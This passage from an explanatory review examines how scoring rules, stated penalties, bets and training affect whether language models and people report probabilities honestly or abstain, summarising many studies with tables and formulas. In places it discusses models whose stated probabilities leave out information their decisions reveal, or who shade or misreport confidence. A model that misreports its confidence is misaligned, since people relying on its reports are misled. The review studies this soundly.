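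Their results include a case where an effective incentive should make a difference. Some of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models tended to report 25% on these, the chance level for four options, even though they were right far more often. If a model is right 40% of the time, reporting 25% instead of 40% worsens its average quadratic score by 0.0225 per question. The benchmark compares models, not prompts, so it doesn't show whether describing the Brier score would raise those reports. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also grades forecasts with a version of the Brier score, but it compares that score with others as training rewards, which are a different kind of incentive from a rule stated in the prompt.

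### Betting with invented money

Describing a score gives a model a mild incentive, since the model may not aim for a good score. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, gave models the explicit goal of making money. Six language models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether a large number is prime. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted whether each answer was correct. They saw the questions and a short description of each answering model, but not its name.

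The questions came in four rounds of 25, so a predictor made 150 predictions per round, and after each round it learned which answers had been correct. Each of the three predictors completed three runs with betting and three without, totaling 5,400 predictions per condition. In the control condition, the prompt described the predictor as a careful forecaster and asked it to make as many correct predictions as possible. In the betting condition, the prompt described it as an expert gambler with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency called LLMCoin. The predictor had to stake between 1 and 100,000 coins on every prediction, winning the stake if right and losing it if wrong. Its total stakes in a round could not exceed its bankroll, and its goal was to make the bankroll as large as possible.

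The predictors were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .089), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.2. Betting runs improved significantly more between the first round and the last, by 12.0 points against 2.9, but almost all of that difference arose between the first two rounds. The betting runs started 4.1 points behind the control runs, went 4.5 points ahead in the second round, and kept roughly the same lead from then on.

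The change may not reflect better judgement about individual questions. Four of the answering models were right on at least 90% of the questions, while the other two were right on 22% and 38%. Someone who always predicted success for the strong models and failure for the weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time without reading the questions. Some betting runs seem to have settled on this strategy after the first round. Two runs by Mistral and one by Qwen matched one another's accuracy in each of the last three rounds (80.0%, 88.0% and 89.3%), as would happen if they all made the same blanket predictions.

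With or without money, a model's best yes/no prediction is the answer it thinks more likely. Neither condition gives it a reason to misreport, so accuracy on these predictions doesn't test honesty. The result about stakes is more relevant, because the stakes gave the predictors a way to express confidence.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
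| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Higher stakes clearly went with more accurate predictions. It is tempting to conclude that the incentive drew out the models' beliefs, but an even-odds bet doesn't reward anyone for matching the stake to the belief. If a bettor gives its own prediction a probability $p$ and stakes $s$, it expects to gain

$$p\,s-(1-p)\,s=(2p-1)\,s.$$

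This is the linear rule again. A report of $r$ under that rule pays one half, plus $r-\tfrac12$ if the event happens or minus $r-\tfrac12$ if it doesn't, which is an even-odds bet with a stake of $r-\tfrac12$. The quadratic rule can also be written as a bet. With $s=r-\tfrac12$, its payment is

$$1-(x-r)^2=\tfrac34\pm s-s^2,$$

with a plus sign if the event happens ($x=1$) and a minus sign if it does not ($x=0$). The extra term $s^2$ works like a fee that rises faster than the stake. With a belief of 0.7, the bet gains 0.4 per unit staked, and the fee makes it unprofitable to raise the stake beyond 0.2, which corresponds to an honest report of 0.7. LLMCoin bets carried no such fee. A bettor who only cared about the expected number of coins would stake as much as possible on anything more likely than not.

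Total stakes are limited, so in the last round, when saving money has no use, a risk-neutral bettor should bet the maximum on as many of its surest predictions as it can afford and one coin on each of the rest. The average bankroll going into that round was 4.3 million coins, enough for about 43 maximum bets and 107 minimum ones. Such a bettor's stakes would show which predictions it ranked highest, but not how confident it was in any of them.

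The models did not maximise their expected winnings, which is partly why their stakes were informative. Moderate stakes alone don't show this, because a model could reasonably split its money evenly among predictions it was equally sure of. But 42% of all bets were between 1,001 and 10,000 coins, and these won only 76% of the time. The models could have moved most of that money to predictions in the next range up, which won 89% of the time and were still well below the maximum stake. A risk-averse bettor would place smaller stakes on less certain predictions, as would a model that treats the stake as a confidence rating and largely ignores the payoff.

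The confidence shown by the stakes may also be fairly coarse. Always predicting success for the strong models would have been right 94% of the time, and always predicting failure for the weak ones 70% of the time. A predictor could therefore produce much of the pattern in the table by staking more on the strong models, whatever the question. Its stakes would still reflect its confidence, but they would give little evidence of how well it can judge one question against another.

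Todasco presents the experiment as a small pilot and suggests replacing the bets with probability forecasts under the Brier or logarithmic score. A condition that asks for a percentage without mentioning money would be equally useful. The control runs produced only yes/no answers, so the pilot can't show that stakes carry more information than asking the model how sure it is. The two prompts also gave the model different roles, so any effect of calling it a gambler can't be separated from the effect of the payoff. In three of the nine betting runs, the model exceeded its bankroll limit by about 0.2% because it added up its own bets incorrectly. This is a reason to check that a model can calculate a payment before drawing strong conclusions from its response.

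### When the reports stay the same

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 barely changed their reports when told about a quadratic rule. This would be good evidence that they were already honest if they maximised whatever payment the prompt described, because a dishonest payment-maximiser would have changed its reports. But the other conditions suggest that they don't maximise the stated payment. The same two models barely changed their reports under absolute error, which would have paid them to exaggerate. Other models moved their reports only slightly towards the extremes for a tip, and the betting models spread their coins in a way that lowered their expected winnings. Each of these controls has flaws, but the flaws are different, and none of the results looks like a model choosing its number to maximise the stated payment.

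This makes the unchanged reports weak evidence of honesty, since a model that doesn't act on the notice would leave a misreport unchanged too. There is also some independent evidence that the reports were incomplete. On the heart disease task, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal effort contained information about the outcome that its reports left out. The squared-error notice changed its reports on that task by 0.09, close to the standard deviation of 0.08 between repeats. Such a small change suggests that the notice didn't prompt the model to report the missing information, but only repeating the decision test under the notice could confirm this.

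A model that ignores the payment and always reports its honest probability is more useful than one that exaggerates when paid to. But a model with a fixed habit of shading its reports would also answer the same way in all five conditions. Questions with a known probability can distinguish this habit from honesty. Suppose the prompt about an urn with seven red balls out of ten also offers the linear payment. For questions about urns, at least, a report of 0.7 would then indicate honesty despite the incentive, 0.6 a habit of shading, and 1 a response to the payment.

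## Stating a penalty for wrong answers

An operator can also reward honesty without asking for a probability. She asks a factual question, accepts either an answer or "I don't know", and states the penalty for a wrong answer. The scoring determines exactly when each option is better. An investigator can therefore check the model's decisions against a known rule instead of guessing how it weighs errors.

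### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, and abstaining earns 0. A model that gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right expects $p-(1-p)L$ from answering. That is more than 0 when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}=t.$$

With $L=3$, the threshold $t$ is 0.75. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure has an expected score of −0.2 and should abstain. The operator can choose the threshold by setting the penalty to $L=t/(1-t)$, which is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 9 points for 0.9, and about 100 points for 0.99.

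A scoring rule can also give points for abstaining. If a right answer earns $a$, a wrong one loses $b$ and "I don't know" earns $g$, the confidence threshold for answering is $(g+b)/(a+b)$. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a 3-point penalty with no points for abstaining.

This payment is proper but not strictly proper, because beliefs of 0.76 and 0.99 lead to the same decision. Its connection to the quadratic rule is easiest to see after dividing every payment by $1+L$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. Imagine that the model reports a probability $r$, and a program then draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and releases the answer if $r$ is higher. With $x=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average payment is

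$$\int_0^r (x-t)\,dt = xr-\tfrac12 r^2=\tfrac12\left[x-(x-r)^2\right].$$

This is half the quadratic rule plus a term that the report can't change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites Schervish's general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold payments. One threshold gives only a coarse reading of a model's belief, but asking the same question at several thresholds shows where the model stops answering. It also provides a test that doesn't require measuring belief, since a model with a steady belief cannot decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and answer it at 0.9.

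Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state plausible falsehoods partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. Their 2025 wording tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and states how many points a mistake, a correct answer and "I don't know" each receive. The preprint gives a penalty of 2 points for this threshold, as Moon points out, but a 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

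A 2026 version of the proposal gives abstentions a score of $t$ instead. Kalai and colleagues tested it on four frontier models, which abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Other tests found that leading models hardly responded to the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt allowed abstention, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked the model to maximise its expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% incorrectly. At the highest penalty, a model that answers every question and gets one in ten wrong has an expected score of 0.9 −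 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question. Models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better.

Overconfidence could explain these results, since a model that is 99.5% sure of every answer should answer even at a penalty of 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by also asking models how confident they were. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on GSM8K, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Neither the stated confidence nor the rate of abstention changed much with the penalty. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

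Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence and compared the result with what the model had done. The figures below are for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 0.91. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold rule applied |
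|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was badly calibrated, but it was so low that the model should have abstained on nearly every question under the rule. It answered most of them anyway. Qwen3-Next-Think's stated confidence was so high that it would have lost heavily even if it had applied the rule perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real belief may differ from its stated confidence and could fit its decisions better. This is a serious possibility, since Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities helped to predict abstention even after accounting for stated confidence.

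### One threshold in several wordings

Instructions can make small open models abstain far more often, but the stated threshold contributes little to the increase. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) on 500 short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. The checkpoints came from four model families, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average abstention rate for several instructions, all but one of which set a threshold of 0.75.

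| Instruction | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Abstain below 75%; abstention scores 75% (the 2026 wording) | 20% |
| The 2026 wording, plus "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |
| Answer only above 75%; mistakes lose 3 points | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" below 75%, which earns 0.75 points | 35% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, no points mentioned | 10% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", no threshold | 55% |
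| The 2026 wording, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Wordings with the same threshold produced abstention rates from 9% to 91%. Allowing "I don't know" without stating a threshold produced more abstention than most of the instructions that stated one. Even the 91% rate doesn't show that the models were obeying the rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. The models declined at some threshold and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for one checkpoint.

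A model that already abstains on more than 90% of questions has little room to abstain more, so Moon also looked at larger models and models from other families. Four of these abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the "I abstain" line, and raising the threshold to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

### Separating three failures in one model

A model can do badly under a stated penalty because it misjudges its own accuracy, because it does not use the payoff, or because it has a fixed tendency to abstain. Moon's figures for the released version of OLMo 3 7B can be used to distinguish these causes. The model's abstention rates on the 500 questions were as follows.

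| Prompt | No rule | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

To test how well the model could judge its own accuracy, Moon first made it answer every question. He then asked in a fresh conversation whether each answer was correct, and recorded the probability of the token "True". With a penalty of 3, a policy of releasing an answer whenever this probability exceeded 0.75 lost 0.887 points per question, so the raw probabilities were much too high. After Moon recalibrated them on 2,540 questions with known answers, the same policy gained 0.036 points per question. The model's judgements were therefore informative, but on the wrong scale. Recalibrating on 200 questions was enough for a small gain, but 100 were too few.

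Miscalibration cannot explain the first row of the table. A model that was overconfident by the same amount at every threshold would still abstain at least as often at 0.9 as at 0.5, but OLMo 3's abstention rate fell from 80% to 68%. In a further test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right, so they didn't have to judge this themselves. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. When the threshold rose by 0.40, the probability at which the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints switched between withholding and giving the answer rose by only 0.07 to 0.31. The OLMo 3 checkpoints relied heavily on the probability Moon supplied, so their main difficulty was probably applying the threshold to it.

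The "I abstain" line raised abstention from 12% to 58% with no payoff in the prompt, and to 97% or 98% at every threshold. This flat rate looks like a habit triggered by the wording, though a model that honestly gave every answer less than a 50% chance would produce it too. At a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, and its forced answers to those were right 32% of the time, so abstaining on all of them was better than answering all of them. It could have done better still by using its recalibrated probabilities. On a larger set of 1,000 questions, a program that applied the 0.5 threshold to those probabilities released 36% of the answers and gained 0.112 points per question, so about two thirds of the released answers were right. OLMo 3 thus shows all three failures, and an abstention rate at one threshold would not have revealed any of them.

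### Paying for "I don't know"

The size of the penalty may matter less than whether the model gets points for abstaining. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. They started with +1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", then multiplied one of these values at a time by 100. In the table, the thresholds come from the formula above, and the share answered is calculated from the error rates they report.

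| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold | Answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | above 1 | 43% | 28.5% |

Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining has far more influence than the penalty. The model did behave this way, but the incentives don't explain why. A penalty of 100 and a reward of 40 both make abstaining the best choice on almost every question, so a model that maximised its points would have reacted about equally to them. The reward probably had more effect because 40 points for "I don't know" is more than a right answer can ever earn, so abstaining is better whatever the model's chance of being right. Responding correctly to the penalty requires weighing 100 points against the chance of being wrong.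 Even with the 40-point reward, the model answered 43% of questions when it should have answered none.

Other parts of the prompt had effects just as large. The complete I-CALM prompt includes the first row's payoffs, a request for a confidence score, and five principles such as "Always tell the truth". GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions with the complete prompt, 76% without the payoffs, 68% without the principles, and only 25% without the request for confidence, even though the confidence score doesn't affect the payoff. Wording affected Llama 3 8B even more. It answered 0.2% of questions when the prompt merely allowed "I don't know", and 45% with the complete I-CALM prompt.

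### Where the studies disagree

The studies report abstention rates from almost zero to more than 90%. Wording accounts for much of this variation, because both Moon and Zong et al. produced large swings that the model's generation can't explain, by changing a line or two of the prompt for a single model.

The studies disagree more about whether models respond to the threshold itself. The four frontier models in the 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues abstained more at higher thresholds, as did the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, including the older GPT-4o. The frontier models in the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Mohamadi and colleagues barely responded. Newer models are therefore not consistently more responsive. Wording may again partly explain the difference, since Wang and Mohamadi stated a penalty in points, while Kalai offered credit for abstaining and Kumaran directly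 instructed models to abstain below a threshold.

Wording isn't the whole explanation, and capability probably matters too. Moon used the same credit wording as Kalai and colleagues on hard factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, but none of his four released models, which were much smaller, abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold far more than the small models did when Moon supplied the probability of being right, but their abstention on their own answers hardly moved. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same frontier models the same questions under both wordings, which none of these studies did.

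### Training on the penalty

Because prompts had failed, Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −$L$ for a wrong answer. With $L=0$, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties from 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At $L=20$, the model abstained on everything. The pattern was similar but weaker for Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, where raising $L$ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%.

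Each of these models was trained with one penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single mathematics model with a penalty that varied by question and was stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points over the full range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible cause. A common training method samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. When a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, raising the threshold $t$ lowers the reward for every answer by the same amount. If all the sampled responses are answers, this change cancels out in the comparison, so the model learns nothing about the threshold unless the sample includes some abstentions.

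Terven and colleagues used this kind of method to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. In tests, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a control group whose training reward ignored the stated threshold, so tying the reward to the threshold did not visibly make the model more responsive to it.

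A separate *selector* worked better. This is a trained copy of the model that estimates the probability that a given answer is right, and a program releases the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The table compares the selector with a filter that takes less compute and uses the original model's own recalibrated judgement. Scores are averages over both test thresholds, and always abstaining scores 0. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, which none of the methods used in training.

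| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best of four trained variants | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Recalibrated filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

The selector's advantage over the filter on TriviaQA was statistically clear and held up in all three training runs, but the differences among the trained variants were not statistically clear. Mohamadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that on competition mathematics their penalty-trained models beat a threshold applied to the stated confidence of a model trained to report it, whenever wrong answers were penalized. The two results need not conflict, because the tasks and the confidence measures differ. It may be easier for a model to learn to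 judge whether its reasoning has worked than whether it remembers a fact.

Moon's attempt to train OLMo 3 to abstain shows that this behavior can be fragile. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds correctly answered more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at 0.75.

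A threshold applied by a program doesn't have this problem, because raising it can never release more answers. But the program needs well-calibrated probabilities, and calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. On NQ-Open, all the methods that Terven and colleagues tested scored below always abstaining. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied the same calibration to the more obscure questions of PopQA, the program released 29% of answers at a threshold of 0.75 and also did worse than releasing none. When the calibration came from PopQA and was applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still useful at a threshold of 0.5. An operator who has a program decide which answers to release therefore still needs a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to the ones she will ask.

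## Hedging, conservatism and attitudes to risk

The thresholds for answering or abstaining and the proof that the quadratic rule favours honesty both assume someone who cares only about her average score. Most people also care about risk. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $45 to an even chance of $100 or nothing is *risk-averse*. She may report a probability closer to one half than the one she believes, to narrow the gap between what she earns if the event happens and what she earns if it doesn't.

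### Why a cautious forecaster reports 0.74

Economists describe risk aversion with a *utility function*, a curve that gives the value a person places on each amount of money. If the curve flattens as the amount grows, an extra dollar matters less to her the more she has. Suppose a forecaster's utility is the square root of her payment, and she believes an event has a probability of 0.8. Her options under the quadratic rule are as follows.

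| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if not | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.866 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.830 | 0.906 |
| 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.836 | 0.907 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.840 | 0.904 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.830 | 0.883 |

The honest report of 0.8 has the highest average payment, but a report of about 0.74 has the highest average utility. Moving from 0.8 to 0.74 lowers her payment by 0.03 if the event happens and raises it by 0.09 if it doesn't. She gives the gain extra weight because it comes when she has least.

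The same calculation works for other degrees of risk aversion. If the slope of the utility curve at a payment of $m$ is proportional to $m^{-\gamma}$, the best report satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-r^2}{1-(1-r)^2}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

A risk-neutral forecaster has $\gamma=0$ and reports her belief. The square root corresponds to $\gamma=\tfrac12$. The fraction in brackets is the payment if the event does not happen divided by the payment if it does. For reports above one half, this fraction is less than 1, so it shrinks the odds she states. If her belief is exactly one half, she reports it without distortion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) cites a general result of this kind, that risk-averse people who maximise expected utility tend to shift their reports towards equal probabilities.

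The size of the effect depends on what she counts as her money. If she mentally adds the payment to 10 units she already owns, her best report is 0.795. Even in the original example, she gains little by misreporting. Reporting 0.74 is worth as much to her as a guaranteed payment of 0.823, while reporting honestly is worth as much as a guaranteed 0.817.

### Other causes of the same average

*Hedging across tasks* means using one payment to insure another. Suppose the same forecaster also holds a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens. She will already be well off if it does, so she wants her forecast to pay more if it doesn't, and her best report falls to 0.68. If the bet instead pays when the event doesn't happen, her best report rises to 0.82, above her belief of 0.8. An operator can remove this motive by choosing at random whether to pay for the bet or the forecast, so that one can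 never insure the other. Her best report then returns to 0.74, which is still below her belief because she dislikes the risk in the forecast payment.

Or she may not be responding to the payment at all. A forecaster who reports 0.8 four times out of five and says "fifty-fifty" the rest of the time has an average report of 0.74, the same as the square-root forecaster. The full set of reports can distinguish them, because only the first forecaster's reports have a spike at one half.

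People's probability reports often cluster at a single value. *Lossed in translation* describes an experiment by Offerman and co-workers in which 93 people reported known probabilities between 0.05 and 1 under a quadratic scoring rule. They reported one half 15.3% of the time, more than three times as often as they should have. A smooth utility curve does not explain this, because it would shift reports a little at every belief instead of clustering them at one value.

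*Loss aversion*, a stronger dislike of losses than liking for equal gains, can produce a spike even when forecasters aren't lazy. A report of one half guarantees a score of 0.75, and a forecaster may come to see any lower score as a loss. If a loss hurts her twice as much as an equal gain pleases her, raising her report slightly above one half is worthwhile only when $p>2(1-p)$, which means her belief $p$ must be above two thirds. The same applies in reverse below one half, so she will report 0.5 for every belief between one third and two thirds.

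| Cause | Pattern in the reports | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Every report shifts towards one half | Larger payments |
| Hedging across tasks | Reports shift against the other bet | Reversing or removing that bet |
| Loss aversion | A spike at the report with a guaranteed payment | Changing the guaranteed payment |
| Habit or low effort | A spike at one half or at round numbers | Little in the payment |

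Shading towards one half isn't universal either. A contest with a single prize for the best score can push forecasts towards the extremes.

### Reports under quadratic payment

The human evidence on the quadratic rule is mixed. For *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?* (2001), Sonnemans and Offerman showed 21 people series of 20 coin tosses. Each coin was equally likely to be fair or "false", and a false coin repeated its previous result with probability 0.7. Participants reported the probability that the coin was false, and a table based on the quadratic rule determined their payment. Sonnemans and Offerman told them in the instructions that stating their true belief was in their interest.

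Sonnemans and Offerman then measured how each participant chose among the same payments when the probabilities were known. Participants chose nine times among 21 gambles with payoffs taken from the payment table. If the chances were 80% and 20%, a risk-neutral person would choose the gamble that matches a report of 80%. Someone who chose the gamble matching 70% would presumably also report 70% when she believed 80%, so the experimenters could interpret her earlier reports of 70% as beliefs of 80%.

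This correction changed very little. After excluding three people whose choices gave no consistent conversion, Sonnemans and Offerman found that 79% of reports were within 5 percentage points of the corrected belief. The average report was 60.8%, close to the average corrected belief of 60.3% but well above the average right answer of 45.9%. The participants seem to have reported their beliefs about the coins faithfully, even though those beliefs were badly wrong.

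In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told participants the chance that a red urn had been selected, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report it. With a quadratic payment, 39.2% of reports differed from the stated chance when participants saw the size of the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. Participants' risk attitudes, measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

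The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because Danz and colleagues counted every departure from a known number, while the earlier study measured how far a correction would move reports. The correction also assumes that people choose a report the way they choose among gambles, but Danz and colleagues have evidence against this from a related scoring rule.

### Paying in chances of a prize

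Under a related rule, the *binarized scoring rule*, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, the prize is fixed and the report determines the chance of winning it. The prize was $8 in the experiments by Danz and colleagues. A report of 0.8 gives a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't, the same numbers as under the quadratic rule. But the forecaster gets either $8 or nothing, so the shape of her utility curve between those amounts has no effect. Anyone who prefers $8 to nothing and maximises her overall chance of getting it should report honestly.

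An operator can run this rule without showing anyone a formula. A program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. When the event happens, the forecaster wins if her report $r$ exceeds the smaller number, which has probability $1-(1-r)^2$. When the event does not happen, she wins if $r$ is below the larger number, which has probability $1-r^2$.

Danz and colleagues tested the binarized rule on students in the urn task, with about 60 in each group. They told every group that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning, and varied only what else each group learned about the incentives. The table shows the share of reports that differed from the stated chance.

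| Information about the incentives | All reports | Stated chance 0.5 | Other stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| How the prize draw works, without figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. False reports in the first group were off by 0.167 on average, too much to be small slips. When the stated chance was not one half, more than half of the false reports in that group lay between it and one half. Another group saw no figures at first but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

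Ordinary risk aversion can't explain a pull towards one half under this rule, and measured risk attitudes again didn't predict it. Participants seem to have compared the two chances of winning without combining them properly. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% in the likely case and raises it from 36% to 51% in the unlikely one. That looks attractive to someone who neglects how unlikely the second case is, and it lowers her overall chance by only one percentage point. Some participants said they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn was chosen.

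Danz and colleagues also ran a version without the forecasting task, in which 162 people chose directly among 11 pairs of winning chances. Participants knew the probability that the first chance would count, which was 20% or 30%. Most did not choose the best pair. At 20%, about half chose a pair that matched a report closer to 50% than the true probability was. These choices were more scattered than the reports had been, although nobody had told these participants which kind of choice was best. A correction based on gambles may therefore adjust for distortions that were never in the reports.

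More favourable evidence on the binarized rule comes from *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012), which found that paying people in chances of winning a prize made them behave as though their utility were linear. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as success, because a rule can reduce the effect of risk aversion while many people still misreport.

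It is also unclear whether paying people for accuracy produces better reports than simply asking them. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid forecasts were better than unpaid ones. In a second experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman had people watch up to 20 slow spins of a wheel of fortune and estimate how much of it was blue. People paid a flat fee watched about as many spins and judged about as well as those paid by the quadratic rule. In the urn task, the group that wasn't shown the figures still competed for $8 and knew that accuracy was the way to win it, so the result is evidence against showing people the figures, not against paying them.

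### Do language models avoid risk?

A model that treated a stated payment as money might hedge its reports as people do. Two 2026 studies measured how models handle risk, but neither used a scoring rule to pay for forecasts.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked nine models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble. In one version, the gamble gave an even chance of 20 game tokens or none, and the sure amount varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The amount at which a model switches to the sure option is its *certainty equivalent*. A risk-neutral model is indifferent at 10, but its measured value is about 9.5 because the experiment used whole tokens. The square-root forecaster would have a certainty equivalent of 5.

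None of the models was nearly that cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 whether the tokens went to itself, a human or another AI. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a human, and Kimi K3 at 9.6 and 7.8. If these choices reflected the same kind of utility curve as in the formula above, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 would report 0.77 and 0.76 on a human's behalf when they believed the probability was 0.8.

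Several models became more cautious when the payoffs were in dollars. In this version, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average payoff, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows what share of the average payoff each model would give up for certainty. It also shows the report that the formula predicts at a belief of 0.8, if the model valued a quadratic payment of that size in the same way.

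| Model | Share given up, $10 | Share given up, $10 million | Predicted report, $10 | Predicted report, $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The square-root forecaster would give up about 7% of such a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk, so at high stakes all four of these models were more cautious than she is. Two smaller open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every scale. Risk attitudes depended on the currency as much as on the model. Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral when it chose tokens for itself, so its predicted report would be 0.80 if the forecast were rewarded in tokens.

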